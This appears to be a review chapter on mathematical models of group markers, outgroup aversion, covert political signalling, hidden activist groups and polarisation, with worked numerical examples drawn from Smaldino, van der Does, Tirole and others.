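With consumer goods, people often lose something by being seen to follow the other group's custom, a loss not considered so far. Pabst Blue Ribbon was an unpopular American beer, loosely associated with the white working class, until bars in Brooklyn and Lower Manhattan started selling it cheaply in the late 1990s. Young urban hipsters took it up, and the brand, which had sold for 63 million dollars in 1985, sold for an estimated 700 million in 2014. Smaldino, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption as a Social Marker*, use the beer to show how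 a neutral product can come to stand for a group, and suspect that the beer's new image put some other drinkers off.

Outgroup aversion means avoiding a practice because the outgroup is associated with it, and it doesn't require hatred of that group. Students in one dormitory stopped wearing a charity wristband after a "nerdy" dormitory took it up, although they had nothing against its residents. Smaldino and colleagues asked what happens when people have this aversion to something useful, such as a cleaner car.

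They give every person the same interest in the product. From time to time a person looks at 30 others and then adopts the product, or keeps it if they already have it, with probability

*P* = *F* × *V*, where *F* = *x*^*λ* and *V* = 1 − *b* + *b* / (1 + e^−(*m*ᵢ − *m*ₒ)).

Here *x* is the share of the 30 who have the product, so *F* reflects its popularity. *V* reflects its association with one group or the other, and depends on the number of adopters seen in the ingroup, *m*ᵢ, minus the number seen in the outgroup, *m*ₒ. The strength of outgroup aversion, *b*, ranges from 0 to 1. Smaldino and colleagues normally set *λ* to 0.3 and *b* to 1.

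Suppose a person sees ten adopters among the 30, which makes *F* about 0.72. The chance of adopting then depends heavily on who the ten are:

| Adopters seen | *V* | Chance of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ingroup, 3 outgroup | 0.98 | 71% |
| 5 ingroup, 5 outgroup | 0.50 | 36% |
| 3 ingroup, 7 outgroup | 0.02 | 1% |

The rule compares numbers of people, not rates of adoption, which makes members of a local minority less likely to adopt. If someone sees 27 members of the outgroup and three of their own group, and a third of each group uses the product, they count nine outgroup adopters and one ingroup adopter. Their chance of adopting is then close to zero, even though the product is equally popular in both groups.

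Smaldino and colleagues placed 2,401 such people in 49 neighbourhoods along a line, with a different group dominant at each end. Five people in the middle neighbourhood had the product at the start. When people mostly looked at their own neighbours, the product spread along the whole line, but usually only the local majority in each neighbourhood used it. Overall, the two groups adopted it at similar rates, and many people who would have benefited went without.

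When most of what people saw came from random places along the line, one group adopted the product and the other rejected it across the whole line. Which group adopted it depended on chance, because a few extra early adopters in one group made the product seem to belong to that group, which put off the other. Smaldino and colleagues conclude that social networking sites and text messages should make more products into group markers across a whole society. When people saw only as far as the next neighbourhood, one group adopted the product late but then largely caught up.

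A simpler version of the model, with equations for two well-mixed groups of 100, shows how small a head start can matter. The number of adopters in the second group, *N*₂, grows at the rate

(0.01 + 0.006*N*₂ − 0.002*N*₁)(100 − *N*₂).

The 0.01 stands for people who adopt without social influence, the 0.006 for encouragement by the ingroup and the 0.002 for the deterrent effect of *N*₁ adopters in the outgroup. The first group follows the same equation except that its members adopt spontaneously a little more often. If they do so 14 per cent more often, the second group adopts late but completely, whereas at 15 per cent it ends with no adopters. Once everyone in the first group has the product, the first bracket is positive only if *N*₂ is above about 32, so a second group with 33 adopters by then will grow to 100, while one with 31 will fall to zero.

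In both versions, polarisation means a gap in who uses a product. This is a form of sorting, not issue or affective polarisation. The modellers set the strength of the aversion, and it stays constant.

Miller, Garibay and colleagues (2023) applied the same adoption rule to social networks in *Network Structure Can Amplify Innovation Adoption and Polarization in Group-Structured Populations*. Their agents observe all of their direct contacts, about six each, and a few people further away. With the usual settings, 70.1 per cent of agents on a grid-like network adopted, compared with 65.6 per cent in the original neighbourhoods. The gap between the groups within neighbourhoods averaged 37.5 per cent on the network and 86.4 per cent in the original setup.

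Part of this large difference probably arises because the models count outgroup adopters rather than using their proportion. If a third of the people in view have the product and all of them belong to the outgroup, someone who sees 30 people counts ten outgroup adopters and has almost no chance of adopting. Someone who sees nine people counts three and still has a chance of about 3 per cent, which adds up over repeated decisions. The models' results are sensitive to this choice, and whether real people react to the number or the proportion of opponents they see with a product is an empirical question.

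The networks also lost their advantage when adoption depended more on popularity. Raising *λ* from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts *F* from 0.50 to 0.20 when one person in ten has the product. At the higher values of *λ* and with full outgroup aversion, fewer agents adopted on the networks than in the neighbourhoods, and the overall gap between the groups was generally at least as large. Across 27,000 runs with varied settings, the strength of outgroup aversion accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in adoption, *λ* for 16 per cent, and the choice between neighbourhoods and the various networks for less than 1 per cent.

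### Precautions in an epidemic

People who reject a precaution against disease because the other group has adopted it can infect others. *Coupled dynamics of behaviour and disease contagion among antagonistic groups* (Smaldino and Jones, 2021) combines this outgroup aversion with a standard epidemic model. In the model, people adopt precautions such as wearing masks or keeping their distance when they see careful members of their own group, and drop them when they see careful members of the other group. The parameter *β* sets the strength of the first effect and *γ* the strength of the second.

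If hardly anyone becomes careful spontaneously and precautions are no burden to maintain, the two groups can settle with the same share of careful people, roughly *β*/(*β* + *γ*). With *β* at 0.3, raising the aversion *γ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that share from about 75 per cent to about 60 per cent. Once *γ* exceeds *β*, this balance is unstable. The group that started first becomes almost entirely careful, and the other abandons precautions after a brief trial.

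Smaldino and Jones modelled a disease that each infected person initially passes to 4.3 others if everyone is careless, and to slightly less than one if everyone is careful. Universal precautions from the first day would therefore end the outbreak. The outbreak began in the group that was quicker to take precautions. When people mixed mainly with their own group and aversion was strong, the first group contained the disease early on, while the second suffered a large epidemic. The disease then returned to the first group, whose members had become less careful, and caused a second wave.

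The pattern resembles what happened in the United States during Covid-19, when Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to endorse masks. Smaldino and Jones warn against using so simple a model for specific predictions. For one thing, their agents don't respond to how many people are ill, and a frightened person might well wear a mask regardless of who else does.

Preferring to learn from one's own group doesn't have to obstruct useful practices. In *Minority group incubators and majority group reservoirs*, Turner, Singleton and colleagues simulated populations in which people learn mainly from their own group. A useful practice spread and lasted better in populations with a minority, a majority and a moderate ingroup preference than in those with more equal groups and a weak preference. The practice could establish itself in the minority, and the majority sustained it once it had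 spread. In the epidemic model, the obstruction comes from people giving up a practice because the other group has it, rather than from people learning mainly from their own group.

### Why tastes keep changing

Outgroup aversion can explain why a group drops a marker, but not why fashions keep changing. If two groups only want to differ, they can each choose a different scarf and keep it. An old explanation, associated with the sociologist Georg Simmel, is that the lower classes imitate the elite, who keep adopting new fashions to set themselves apart, but many fashions start among people with no special status.

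Golman, Bugbee and colleagues (2020), in *Hipsters and the Cool*, get endless change from two motives that operate inside a single group. People want to resemble those around them, but they don't want to be identical to anyone. In the model, a person loses the square of the distance between their own choice and the average choice of the people they watch, and also loses *λ* for each of those people who has made exactly the same choice. (This *λ* measures the wish to be unique and has nothing to do with the one in the adoption rule.)

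For example, three friends choose the width of their trousers in whole centimetres. Ann watches Ben, Ben watches Cat and Cat watches Ann. With *λ* = 1.5, the penalty is 1.5 for matching the person one watches, 1 for being one centimetre away and 4 for being two away, so each friend wants to be exactly one centimetre away. If Ann wears 25, Ben 26 and Cat 25, then Cat matches Ann and has to move to 24 or 26. Either move leaves Ben at the wrong distance from Cat, and when Ben adjusts, Ann has to adjust as well. They can never all be satisfied, because each would need an odd number if the person they watch has an even one, and vice versa, which is impossible in a circle of three.

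Golman and colleagues prove that if everyone watches everyone else and people keep switching to choices that suit them better, their tastes must eventually settle. On 25 simulated social networks of 100 people, tastes settled less often when the wish to be unique (*λ*) was stronger. They settled in 69 per cent of trials when *λ* was 0.5, in 18 per cent when it was 1.5 and in about 1 per cent when it was 5. Changes also tended to continue in the same direction for a while, as real fashions do.

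In a further version of the model, people could also choose whom to watch, and they changed their contacts only when it suited them. They sometimes sorted themselves into separate circles, and the average styles of these circles differed more than the styles of people within each one. Nobody in the model wanted to differ from another group. So if a researcher finds that Democrats and Republicans dress differently, or that one side has abandoned a style, they can't assume that either side was avoiding the other.

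### When a marker bridges and when it divides

The coordination and aversion models differ mainly in the payoff they assign to doing as the other side does. In the example of the huggers, using the majority's greeting is second best but still gives a hugger a payoff of 1. Suppose that using the other side's greeting also reduces a person's payoff by *k*, because it feels like going over to that side. If *k* is below 1, a hugger who meets a handshaker still does better to shake hands. If *k* is above 1 for both groups, neither switches greeting and mixed meetings fail. The huggers' average payoff falls to 0.6 and the handshakers' falls from 2 to 1.4.

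The pin is the same in both cases, but people now have a stronger reason to use it to avoid each other. When mixed meetings worked, handshakers gained nothing by staying among themselves. Now a handshaker could raise their average from 1.4 to 2 by avoiding anyone with a pin, and a hugger could raise theirs from 0.6 to 2 by meeting only other huggers.

One side can prevent this by accommodating the other. If only the huggers refuse to give way, the handshakers can hug them and still average 1.7. But the handshakers would first have to notice the pins, and a majority used to getting its own way may never have learned to look for them.

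It also matters whether people can separate the marker from the practice. A hugger can wear the pin and still shake hands. But someone who wants a hybrid car without looking like an environmentalist can't separate the two if the car itself is the marker. Smaldino and colleagues suggest making such products less recognisable as markers, or offering equivalent ones to different groups. When they introduced two competing brands at the same time, each brand could become entirely associated with one of the groups. Cadillac and Ford tried something like this in 2014, when they advertised their plug-in hybrids with appeals to contrasting values. If this works, both groups drive cleaner cars, but people can still tell from the brand which group a driver belongs to.

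## Signals hidden from the other side

People on either side who know the reputations of Cadillac and Ford can guess which group a hybrid's driver belongs to. Many people would rather control who can identify their group. In the trust game, small minorities had the strongest reason to make their signals hard for outsiders to read, though a politician with a wide audience may also want to do this.

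Former US president George W. Bush, for example, routinely mentioned his opposition to the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Few listeners would have found that objectionable. But van der Does and colleagues recount that many evangelical conservatives saw the ruling as the moral equivalent of *Roe v. Wade*, which upheld the right to abortion in 1973. To them, the remark was a covert signal that Bush was committed to overturning *Roe*.

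### Getting along with people who differ

Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018) built the first formal model of covert signals in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*. The people in the model have no reason to cheat each other, but they do better with partners who share their norms or tastes. A fraction *s* of all pairs have enough in common to count as similar.

Everyone first sends a signal. A share *R* of all receivers notice an overt signal and learn from it whether the sender is similar to them. A smaller share, *r*, of similar receivers notice a covert signal, and dissimilar receivers never do. Receivers like a sender they know to be similar and dislike one they know to be dissimilar. If they notice no signal, "generous" receivers stay neutral and "churlish" ones dislike the sender.

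Suppose there are 100 receivers, of whom 20 are similar to the sender, and that *R* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.4.

| Signal | Receivers who like the sender | Who dislike the sender, if all are generous | Who dislike the sender, if all are churlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 16 | 64 | 84 |
| Covert | 8 | 0 | 92 |

These attitudes affect the sender differently depending on how people find partners. Sometimes people have no choice, as when a teacher pairs two students for a project. A partner who dislikes the sender then makes the work harder. The covert signal is much safer than the overt one if receivers are generous, but does slightly worse if they are churlish, because more of the similar receivers miss it. The two signals do equally well when the share of churlish receivers is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *sr*/*R*), or 89 per cent in this example.

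At other times people choose their partners and benefit only from a similar one. Suppose someone who likes the sender is twice as likely as a neutral person to team up with them, and someone who dislikes the sender is half as likely. If all the receivers are generous, an overt signaller gets a similar partner 43 per cent of the time and a covert signaller 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random pairing.

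If a similar partner is worth 1 and an unwilling partner's dislike subtracts 0.5, the overt signal does about 0.17 better than the covert one when people choose their partners and 0.32 worse when they can't. The covert signal is therefore better when people choose their partners in fewer than about 65 per cent of encounters. This calculation leaves out what the sender thinks of the receivers. In the full model, both partners' attitudes count and mutual dislike lowers each partner's payoff further, so receivers have a reason to stay neutral towards strangers they may have to work with.

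Smaldino and colleagues then let signals and attitudes spread according to their success. Covert signals took over when similar people were rare, the code was hard to notice and attitudes had little influence on who paired up. Overt signals took over when people became much better at avoiding those they disliked. In an intermediate case, both kinds survived. Covert signals did better when dislike did more harm, but not enough to overcome the advantage of overt signals in a population where most people were similar, since an overt signaller there has few people to offend.

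A code works best when many of its intended readers miss it. If nearly all similar people noticed it, a receiver who noticed nothing could infer that the sender was probably dissimilar. Receivers would then benefit from disliking strangers whenever they noticed no signal, and the code would no longer protect its senders.

Smaldino and colleagues also try to connect the model to research in which conservatives in the industrialised West tended to see ambiguous people as hostile, while liberals tended to see them as neutral. They suggest that conservatives may expect more similarity from those they signal to and less harm from offending the rest. The connection is loose because the model has one population with a common mix of attitudes and no opposing parties.

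Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, extended the theory with another evolutionary model. They argue that covert signalling is advantageous when people are generous towards strangers, when being discovered to be dissimilar is harmful, and when people can't interact only with the partners they prefer. It should therefore be more common in "invisible" minorities, whose members are less likely to meet one another by chance. They need some signal to find one another, but an open one would mostly reach people outside the minority.

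### How many outsiders make a code worthwhile

The theory assumes that dissimilar people never notice a covert signal. Van der Does and colleagues dropped this assumption and defined the payoffs for someone posting to an audience of *n* people, a share *d* of whom belong to the outgroup. Each person who recognises a fellow member likes the post, which raises the sender's payoff by *b*. Each person who recognises an opponent dislikes it, which lowers the payoff by *c*. The sender also gets a fixed amount, *w*₀, for taking part.

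An overt signal reaches everyone with probability *R*, so it pays

*w*₀ + *R*[(1 − *d*)*nb* − *dnc*].

A covert signal reaches ingroup members with probability *r*ᵢ and outgroup members with a lower probability, *r*ₒ, so it pays

*w*₀ + *r*ᵢ(1 − *d*)*nb* − *r*ₒ*dnc*.

Switching to the covert signal loses (*R* − *r*ᵢ)*b* for each ingroup member in the audience and saves (*R* − *r*ₒ)*c* for each outgroup member. It therefore pays when

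*d* > (*R* − *r*ᵢ)*b* / [(*R* − *r*ᵢ)*b* + (*R* − *r*ₒ)*c*].

Van der Does and colleagues estimated *R* at 0.8, *r*ᵢ at 0.6 and *r*ₒ at 0.5 from participants' ratings of political tweets in their experiment. A like earned 1 cent, and a dislike cost either 1 cent or half a cent. At the high cost, the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), so the covert signal is better once outsiders exceed 40 per cent of the audience. At the low cost, the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or about 57 per cent. The table gives the expected payoff of one post to ten people, in cents above *w*₀.

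| Outsiders among the ten | Overt, *c* = 1 | Covert, *c* = 1 | Overt, *c* = 0.5 | Covert, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 | −6.4 | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.65 |

Someone who posts nothing gets *w*₀, which is better than the payoff from either signal when nine of the ten are outsiders. Van der Does and colleagues compare only the two signals, but suggest that later versions of the model should include the decision whether to signal at all. If silence is allowed, the covert signal is the best choice only when outsiders make up between 40 and 55 per cent of the audience at the high cost, or between 57 and 71 per cent at the low cost. This partly undermines the prediction that people in the smallest minorities should use covert signals the most, since many of them would do better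 to stay silent.

This upper limit exists because outsiders sometimes notice the code. If they never did (*r*ₒ = 0), the code would beat an overt signal once outsiders made up 20 per cent of a high-cost audience, and it would never do worse than silence. If outsiders notice the code as often as members do, it is not the best choice for any audience. An overt signal is better whenever the audience is friendly enough to make the code worth using, and silence is at least as good otherwise.

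### When outsiders learn the code

Outsiders often have reason to learn a code, if only to find out who their opponents are. "Let's go Brandon" began as a covert insult to Joe Biden and became an overt one as outsiders learned its meaning. Dunivin and Smaldino (2024), in *Dynamics of covert signaling*, modelled this process with ingroup and outgroup members who both learn what signals mean. They found three patterns, depending on how likely the outgroup was to detect a signal and how harmful detection would be. In saturation, every signal becomes a lasting convention. In cycling, new signals replace old ones as outsiders learn them. In suppression, no informative signal ever becomes established.

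An invented example based on the payoffs above shows how cost alone could produce all three patterns. Suppose the audience has five members and five outsiders. A new code reaches 10 per cent of members and 5 per cent of outsiders. An old code that outsiders have learnt reaches 60 per cent of both groups.

| Cost of a dislike | Payoff of the new code | Payoff of the old code | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
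| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 | People keep the old code |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | People switch to the new one |
| 3 | −0.25 | −6 | Nobody starts a code |

In the last row, a code that reached 60 per cent of members and only 10 per cent of outsiders would have a payoff of 1.5. A group that already had such a code could keep using it, but the first people to try a new one would lose too much for it to catch on.

Fashions can also keep cycling because people drop a signal once the outgroup learns to read it. The friends in the trousers example instead kept changing what they wore in response to each other. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would need to know who could read the old signal, and when.

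Codes may well reduce open hostility. In the example with 100 generous receivers, 64 dislike the overt signaller and none dislike the covert one, although both hold the same views. Van der Does and colleagues suggest that covert signalling may be "a sign of a functioning cosmopolitanism", but also that some people may have reason to fear exposure. A rise in coded talk is consistent with both explanations, because in their payoff equations codes become more advantageous when audiences become more mixed or when being disliked does more harm. These models assume the dislike, so they can't explain where it came from.

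### When silence looks suspicious

In the payoff equations, a silent person gets *w*₀ regardless of what anyone else does, which is too simple if people know that some of their opponents are hiding. Van der Does and colleagues mention Van Duyn's account of a group of women in rural Texas who opposed Trump and met in secret because they feared for their businesses or marriages. If their neighbours heard that such a group existed, they might suspect any woman in town who never talked about politics.

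In *Safe Spaces*, Tirole (2026) builds a model around this kind of suspicion. Each person has a type, *v*, which is negative for people on the left and positive for people on the right. They can act for the left, act for the right or do nothing. Acting for the right is worth *v* to them and acting for the left is worth −*v*, minus a cost *c* in either case. A person whose actions nobody could observe would therefore act only if *v* was further than *c* from zero.

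Activists always learn who else has acted for their side. An activist can hide the act from everyone else, including the moderates who do nothing, at a hiding cost, *h*. This cost could come from avoiding public places or giving up friends who might talk. Tirole calls a group of activists who hide their acts a safe space, which could be a club, a church or an online group.

People also receive an image payoff, which is what they gain or lose from others' beliefs about them. An onlooker assigns everyone who looks the same the average type of that group. In the version that Tirole calls positional, the onlooker's opinion adds *µ* × *θ* × (the assigned type) to the person's payoff, where *µ* is the intensity of image concerns and the weight *θ* is positive for onlookers on the right and negative for those on the left. If *µ* is 1 and *θ* equals the onlooker's own type, an onlooker of type 0.8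 who assigns someone type 0.5 adds 0.4 to that person's payoff, and an onlooker of type −0.8 subtracts 0.4.

Moderates can't prove that they are moderate, because a person can show a party card but can't easily show that they don't have one. Even if moderates can display their position publicly, activists may copy them and lead a double life. Tirole's examples include people who practise the dominant religion in public and their own in secret.

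### A case with numbers

Suppose types are spread evenly from −1 to 1, acting has a cost of 0.5, *µ* is 1, the weight equals the onlooker's type and hiding has no cost. If nobody can observe anyone, the half of the population with types above 0.5 or below −0.5 acts. The same half acts if everything is public, because the approval an activist gets from one side cancels the disapproval from the other.

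If activists can hide, everyone above some cutoff, *v*, joins the hidden group on the right, and everyone below −*v* joins the one on the left. Members of the right-wing group assign each other the group's average type, (1 + *v*)/2. They can't tell whether an outsider is a moderate or a hidden left-winger, so they assign outsiders the average of all types from −1 to *v*, (*v* − 1)/2. The difference between these averages is 1 whatever the cutoff.

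The opinions of the right-wing group carry a total weight of (1 − *v*²)/4, which comes from adding up its members' types as shares of the population. Joining the group therefore raises a person's image payoff by (1 − *v*²)/4. It costs them nothing with anybody else, because nobody else can see it. The person at the cutoff is indifferent between joining and doing nothing, so

*v* − 0.5 + (1 − *v*²)/4 = 0.

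The solution is 2 − √3, or about 0.27, so 73 per cent of people take sides. Some of them, equal to 23 per cent of the population, would do nothing in private. Someone of type 0.4, for instance, loses 0.1 by acting but gains 0.23 in esteem from the group.

Moderates are under pressure to join a side because each group assumes that people who stay out lean towards the other. The right-wing group takes a perfect moderate, whose type is 0, for a −0.37, and the left-wing group takes the same person for a 0.37. The moderate loses 0.08 with each group, or 0.17 in all, but would lose nothing if everything were public. Tirole calls this the amalgam effect. A moderate who joins one side wins its approval and looks no worse to the other, which already suspected them.

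In this version, one person's gain in image is always another's loss, so image payoffs sum to zero across the population. Average welfare still falls, from 0.125 with everything public to 0.098 with hidden groups, because so many people act against their own taste.

### How activism becomes open

When hiding carries a penalty, the activists nearest the cutoff drop out first. If the penalty is larger, some of the others stop hiding. The table continues the same example.

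| Cost of hiding | Cutoff | Share who take sides | Share of activists who hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 73% | All |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 67% | All |
| 0.11 | 0.43 | 57% | About half |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 50% | None |

All activists hide if the cost of hiding is below about 0.08, and none do if it is above about 0.14. Between these values, some hide and others go public. Each activist who goes public makes silent people look less suspicious, which improves the cover that hiding offers and keeps it worthwhile for some.

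Tirole proves that this sequence holds for a wide range of image payoffs, and that across this range activism always falls as hiding becomes harder. By contrast, publicity usually increases acts that nearly everyone admires, such as giving to charity, because donors gain approval from everyone who sees them. When an act is divisive, hiding it from the other side lets people gain their own side's approval without the other side's hostility.

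Whether hidden groups push people further than they privately want to go depends on the kind of image those people care about. Suppose people care only about the most hostile onlooker, and lose 0.2 times the distance between that onlooker's type and the type the onlooker assigns to them. With free hiding, the cutoff is 0.5, so people do what they would do in private. If everything is public, the cutoff rises to 0.67 and only a third take sides, because the rest are afraid. Average welfare is higher with hidden groups (−0.125, against −0.144), although moderates still lose some reputation. In this case the groups mainly protect people who would otherwise give up something they care about.

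These two cases lead to opposite recommendations about privacy, and the theory doesn't determine which is right. Researchers would have to find out whether people join hidden political groups mainly to impress friends or to escape enemies. A secret meeting in rural Texas sounds more like escape, and a boastful private chat group more like an attempt to impress.

### Competition in zeal

Members of a hidden group know that everyone in it is on their side but not how committed each person is, so they may compete to look more committed. Tirole adds an extreme act, such as spreading a conspiracy theory, boycotting a speaker or attacking an opponent. Suppose this act is worth 1.5 times a person's type and costs 1.05, while ordinary activism is still worth the type itself and costs 0.5.

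Nobody would choose the extreme act in private. Even the most committed person (type 1) gets only 1.5 − 1.05 = 0.45 from it, compared with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from ordinary activism. Nobody chooses it in public either, because approval and disapproval still cancel out.

In the hidden group, however, a first extreme act would stand out. Tirole assumes that the others would attribute it to the person with the most to gain, so they would take whoever did it for a 1 instead of the group's average, 0.63. Because the group's opinions have a weight of 0.23, the person would gain 0.085 from this improvement and lose only 0.05 on the act itself. A group with only ordinary activism therefore can't last.

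In the new equilibrium, members with types above about 0.93 perform the extreme act, and those between about 0.28 and 0.93 remain ordinary activists. Roughly one activist in eleven does something that no activist would choose without an audience. The ordinary activists lose too, because others now estimate their type at 0.61. Someone who judged the group's opinions by its most extreme acts would overestimate how much people's tastes differ. Tirole gives a similar warning about inferring polarisation from behaviour in groups.

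The competition can also stop members from listening to opponents, since curiosity about the other side may look like wavering. Leaders can add to the pressure by threatening to expel members or reveal their membership.

But the group's more moderate members can ban the extreme act if they control the group. All members then have the same image again. A member of type 1 who left to perform the extreme act in secret would lose 0.05 on the act and 0.23 in image, because former allies could no longer tell them from an outsider. If they left and performed it in public, they would lose less, about 0.11 in total. Tirole therefore finds an equilibrium in which the moderates impose the ban and the extremists stay.

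This shows that no extremist gains by being the only one to leave, which is weaker than predicting that groups will restrain themselves. It does not constrain extremists who run the group, and leaders who benefit from zeal have no reason to ban it.

### Do hidden groups sustain polarisation?

Tirole represents polarisation by moving people's tastes away from the centre, leaving fewer moderates and more extremists. This is closest to issue polarisation. In the positional version, this shift enlarges the hidden groups for two reasons. More people have tastes strong enough to pass any given cutoff, and the cutoff falls because the group's esteem is worth more and outsiders seem more distant from the group.

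To see the size of each effect, suppose tastes are concentrated in the centre, with the number of people at each type falling in a straight line to zero at −1 and 1. With the same costs and weights as before, the cutoff is 0.42 and 33 per cent of people join a hidden group. If tastes then spread out evenly and the cutoff stays at 0.42, the share rises to 58 per cent. When the cutoff also falls to 0.27, the share rises to 73 per cent.

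The cutoff rises in the wording of Tirole's proposition about polarisation but falls in its proof, as it does in this example. The proof must be right, because a higher cutoff would reduce the membership of hidden groups, contradicting the proposition's claim that changes in behaviour add to their growth.

Polarisation on one side can enlarge the hidden groups on both. If the right becomes more extreme, members of the left-wing group think worse of anyone who hasn't joined them, since that person might be a hidden right-winger. More people on the moderate left then join to escape suspicion. If right-wing ideas spread among people who aren't activists, the left-wing group still grows but the right-wing one shrinks, because the right thinks better of those who stay out.

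Hidden groups could also distort how each side sees the other. In one extension, people care more about the opinions of those who resemble them. At intermediate hiding costs, the most extreme activists may then act openly because they care little what opponents think, while milder activists continue to hide. Outsiders would see only the most extreme activists and might conclude that the whole side was like them. The onlookers in Tirole's model don't make this mistake, because they know how everyone behaves and correctly infer averages.

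In this model, polarised tastes cause hiding, but hidden groups can't polarise tastes because each person's type is fixed. Someone of type 0.3 who joins the right-wing group for its approval is still type 0.3 after years of membership. If membership gradually made such people more extreme, the wider spread of tastes would lower the cutoff and draw in more moderates, who might become more extreme in turn. That loop is plausible, but Tirole doesn't derive it. The model also assumes the onlookers' disapproval, so it can't explain growth in affective polarisation.

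Tirole's model could explain why separation might last. When people choose repeatedly, hidden groups can continue indefinitely with the same members, because anyone who quits loses the group's esteem and gains nothing from outsiders, who never knew they belonged. In a public setting, by contrast, someone who does nothing for a while builds a record of moderation, and onlookers later judge their activism less harshly.

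Friendships can make separation still harder to reverse. Suppose people can keep their activism secret only if all their friends belong to the group. They lose 2 a year in missed company if they limit themselves to such friends, and they lose 10 each time they change friends in either direction. In normal times secrecy is worth 1 a year, so nobody limits their friendships to the group. Then a killing or a war abroad makes group membership dangerous, and secrecy is worth 25 for a year. People change their friends and gain 13 overall that year. After the danger passes, returning to mixed company would gain them only 1 a year, so they would need ten years to recover the 10 lost by changing friends again. Many would keep only friends from the group, although their tastes are the same as before the crisis and they no longer have much to hide.

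## Models of polarisation with and without signalling

In Tirole's model, many moderates take sides because of what a hidden group would otherwise think of them. Other models produce polarisation among people who don't care what onlookers think of them, so signalling may not be needed to explain it. Signalling also doesn't always lead to polarisation in models that include it.

### Guessing politics from moral values

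*Political Polarization and Fractionalisation from Rational Values-Based Inference* (Navarre, Pedersen and Moore, 2025) simulates networks of about 100 people, roughly half of them liberal and half conservative. Nobody can see anyone else's politics. Each person gives a weight to each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. The starting weights come from real Americans' answers to a questionnaire, so liberals and conservatives start with different weights.

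In each round, each person chooses which of two randomly drawn values to signal, usually the one they weight more heavily, and everyone sees the choice. The model stores each weight as two running totals, one of evidence for the value and one of evidence against it. The weight is the first total divided by the sum of both. If Ann signals care, observers add 1 to the evidence that she values care and ¼ to the evidence against her holding each of the other four values.

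Ann's signal also changes the observers' own values. It adds e^−*w*/(*N* − 1) to an observer's evidence for care, and a quarter of that to the evidence against each of the other values, where *N* is the number of people and *w* is how different the observer believes Ann's values are from their own. In a network of 101 people, Ann's signal adds 0.01 if her values seem identical to the observer's (*w* = 0), but only 0.0005 if *w* is 3. People also learn from their own signals, which add 1.

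In 50 simulations of 1,500 rounds each, liberals and conservatives converged on the same moderate values, and the clusters that formed contained both. This happened even though people learn mostly from those who seem similar, which might be expected to drive the camps apart.

Navarre and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People in the network never completely exclude anyone from influencing them, and they may learn too much from their own signals, which depend heavily on the random choices they face. A rough calculation suggests that the second reason could be enough. Someone who ignores everybody else and gives care a weight of 0.8 and the other values 0.5 will face care in 40 per cent of choices. Under a standard version of the choice rule, they pick it in 57 per cent of those choices, so they signal care in 23 per cent of rounds. An average round adds 0.23 to the evidence for care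 and 0.77/4 = 0.193 to the evidence against it, which pulls the weight down towards 0.54. As the weight falls, the person signals care less often, and the weight keeps falling towards 0.5. If people would lose their distinctive values even in isolation, the simulations are poor evidence that exchanging signals brings camps together.

In *Simulating Political Polarization as a Function of Uncertain Inference*, Pedersen and Moore (2023) started from the same theory and found that the population split politically. They put about 1,900 simulated people on a grid, where each could see only the latest five moral choices of up to eight neighbours. People classed each neighbour as ingroup or not, and learned only from those they had classed as ingroup twice in a row. Anyone with fewer than five ingroup neighbours moved to a random empty square. Clusters of people with the same politics formed quickly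 and lasted, and the liberal clusters were larger and more uniform than the conservative ones.

Navarre and colleagues compare the two models and suggest that a split may need some or all of four conditions: people class others as simply ingroup or not, see the outgroup as the opposite of the ingroup, keep track of only a few others, and give their own signals less weight relative to other people's.

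Moving house may matter as much as any of these. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that people who prefer similar neighbours can end up segregated even when everyone's group is visible. The grid model shows that people can also separate when they have to guess their neighbours' group, but not that signalling makes them separate more. Pedersen and Moore also report results only for the level of tolerance at which people guessed their neighbours' politics most accurately, which is where sorting by politics should be easiest.

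### Silent moderates and anxious candidates

Signals can make a population look polarised when it isn't. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models people who have fixed opinions on a public question and choose whether to post about it and how fiercely. Posting is more rewarding when their own side posts fiercely and less rewarding when the other side does. In equilibrium, people with extreme opinions tend to post fiercely while moderates tend to keep quiet.

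Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from −5 to 5. Ten choose each extreme, 40 choose −1 and 40 choose 1. The average supporter is at 1.8 and the average opponent at −1.8, a gap of 3.6. If the 80 moderates stay silent, anyone who judges opinion by what people post sees a gap of 10.

Organisations that want to shift public opinion can make this worse by persuading people that the other side is more extreme than it is. The platform's recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, then directs some users to these organisations to keep them engaged. The silent people in the resulting communities tend to hold moderate opinions but believe that others are extreme. They might come to dislike the opponents they imagine, which would be real affective polarisation, but the model doesn't include this step.

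Politicians have stronger reasons than most people to care about their audience. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics*, model candidates who are either "normal" or "elite-captured". Voters usually prefer normal candidates but can't tell which are which. They hear campaign rhetoric through noise, such as confused reporting, and candidates find it costly to campaign far from their real views. On each issue, candidates of both types shift their rhetoric away from their real position by

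*λd*/(2*cσ*²).

Here *d* is the distance between the normal type's position and the elite-captured type's, and the shift is away from the elite-captured type. The cost of misrepresenting one's position is *c*, and *σ*² is the noise. The multiplier *λ* is the same for every issue and rises with the rewards of office.

Suppose *λ*, *d* and *c* are all 1, and noise is 4 on economic policy, which is hard to follow, but 1 on cultural policy. Candidates then shift by 0.125 on economics and 0.5 on culture. How much voters care about each issue affects only *λ*, so culture can dominate a campaign even if voters care more about the economy. Voters value the cultural rhetoric because it helps them guess what a candidate will do about the economy.

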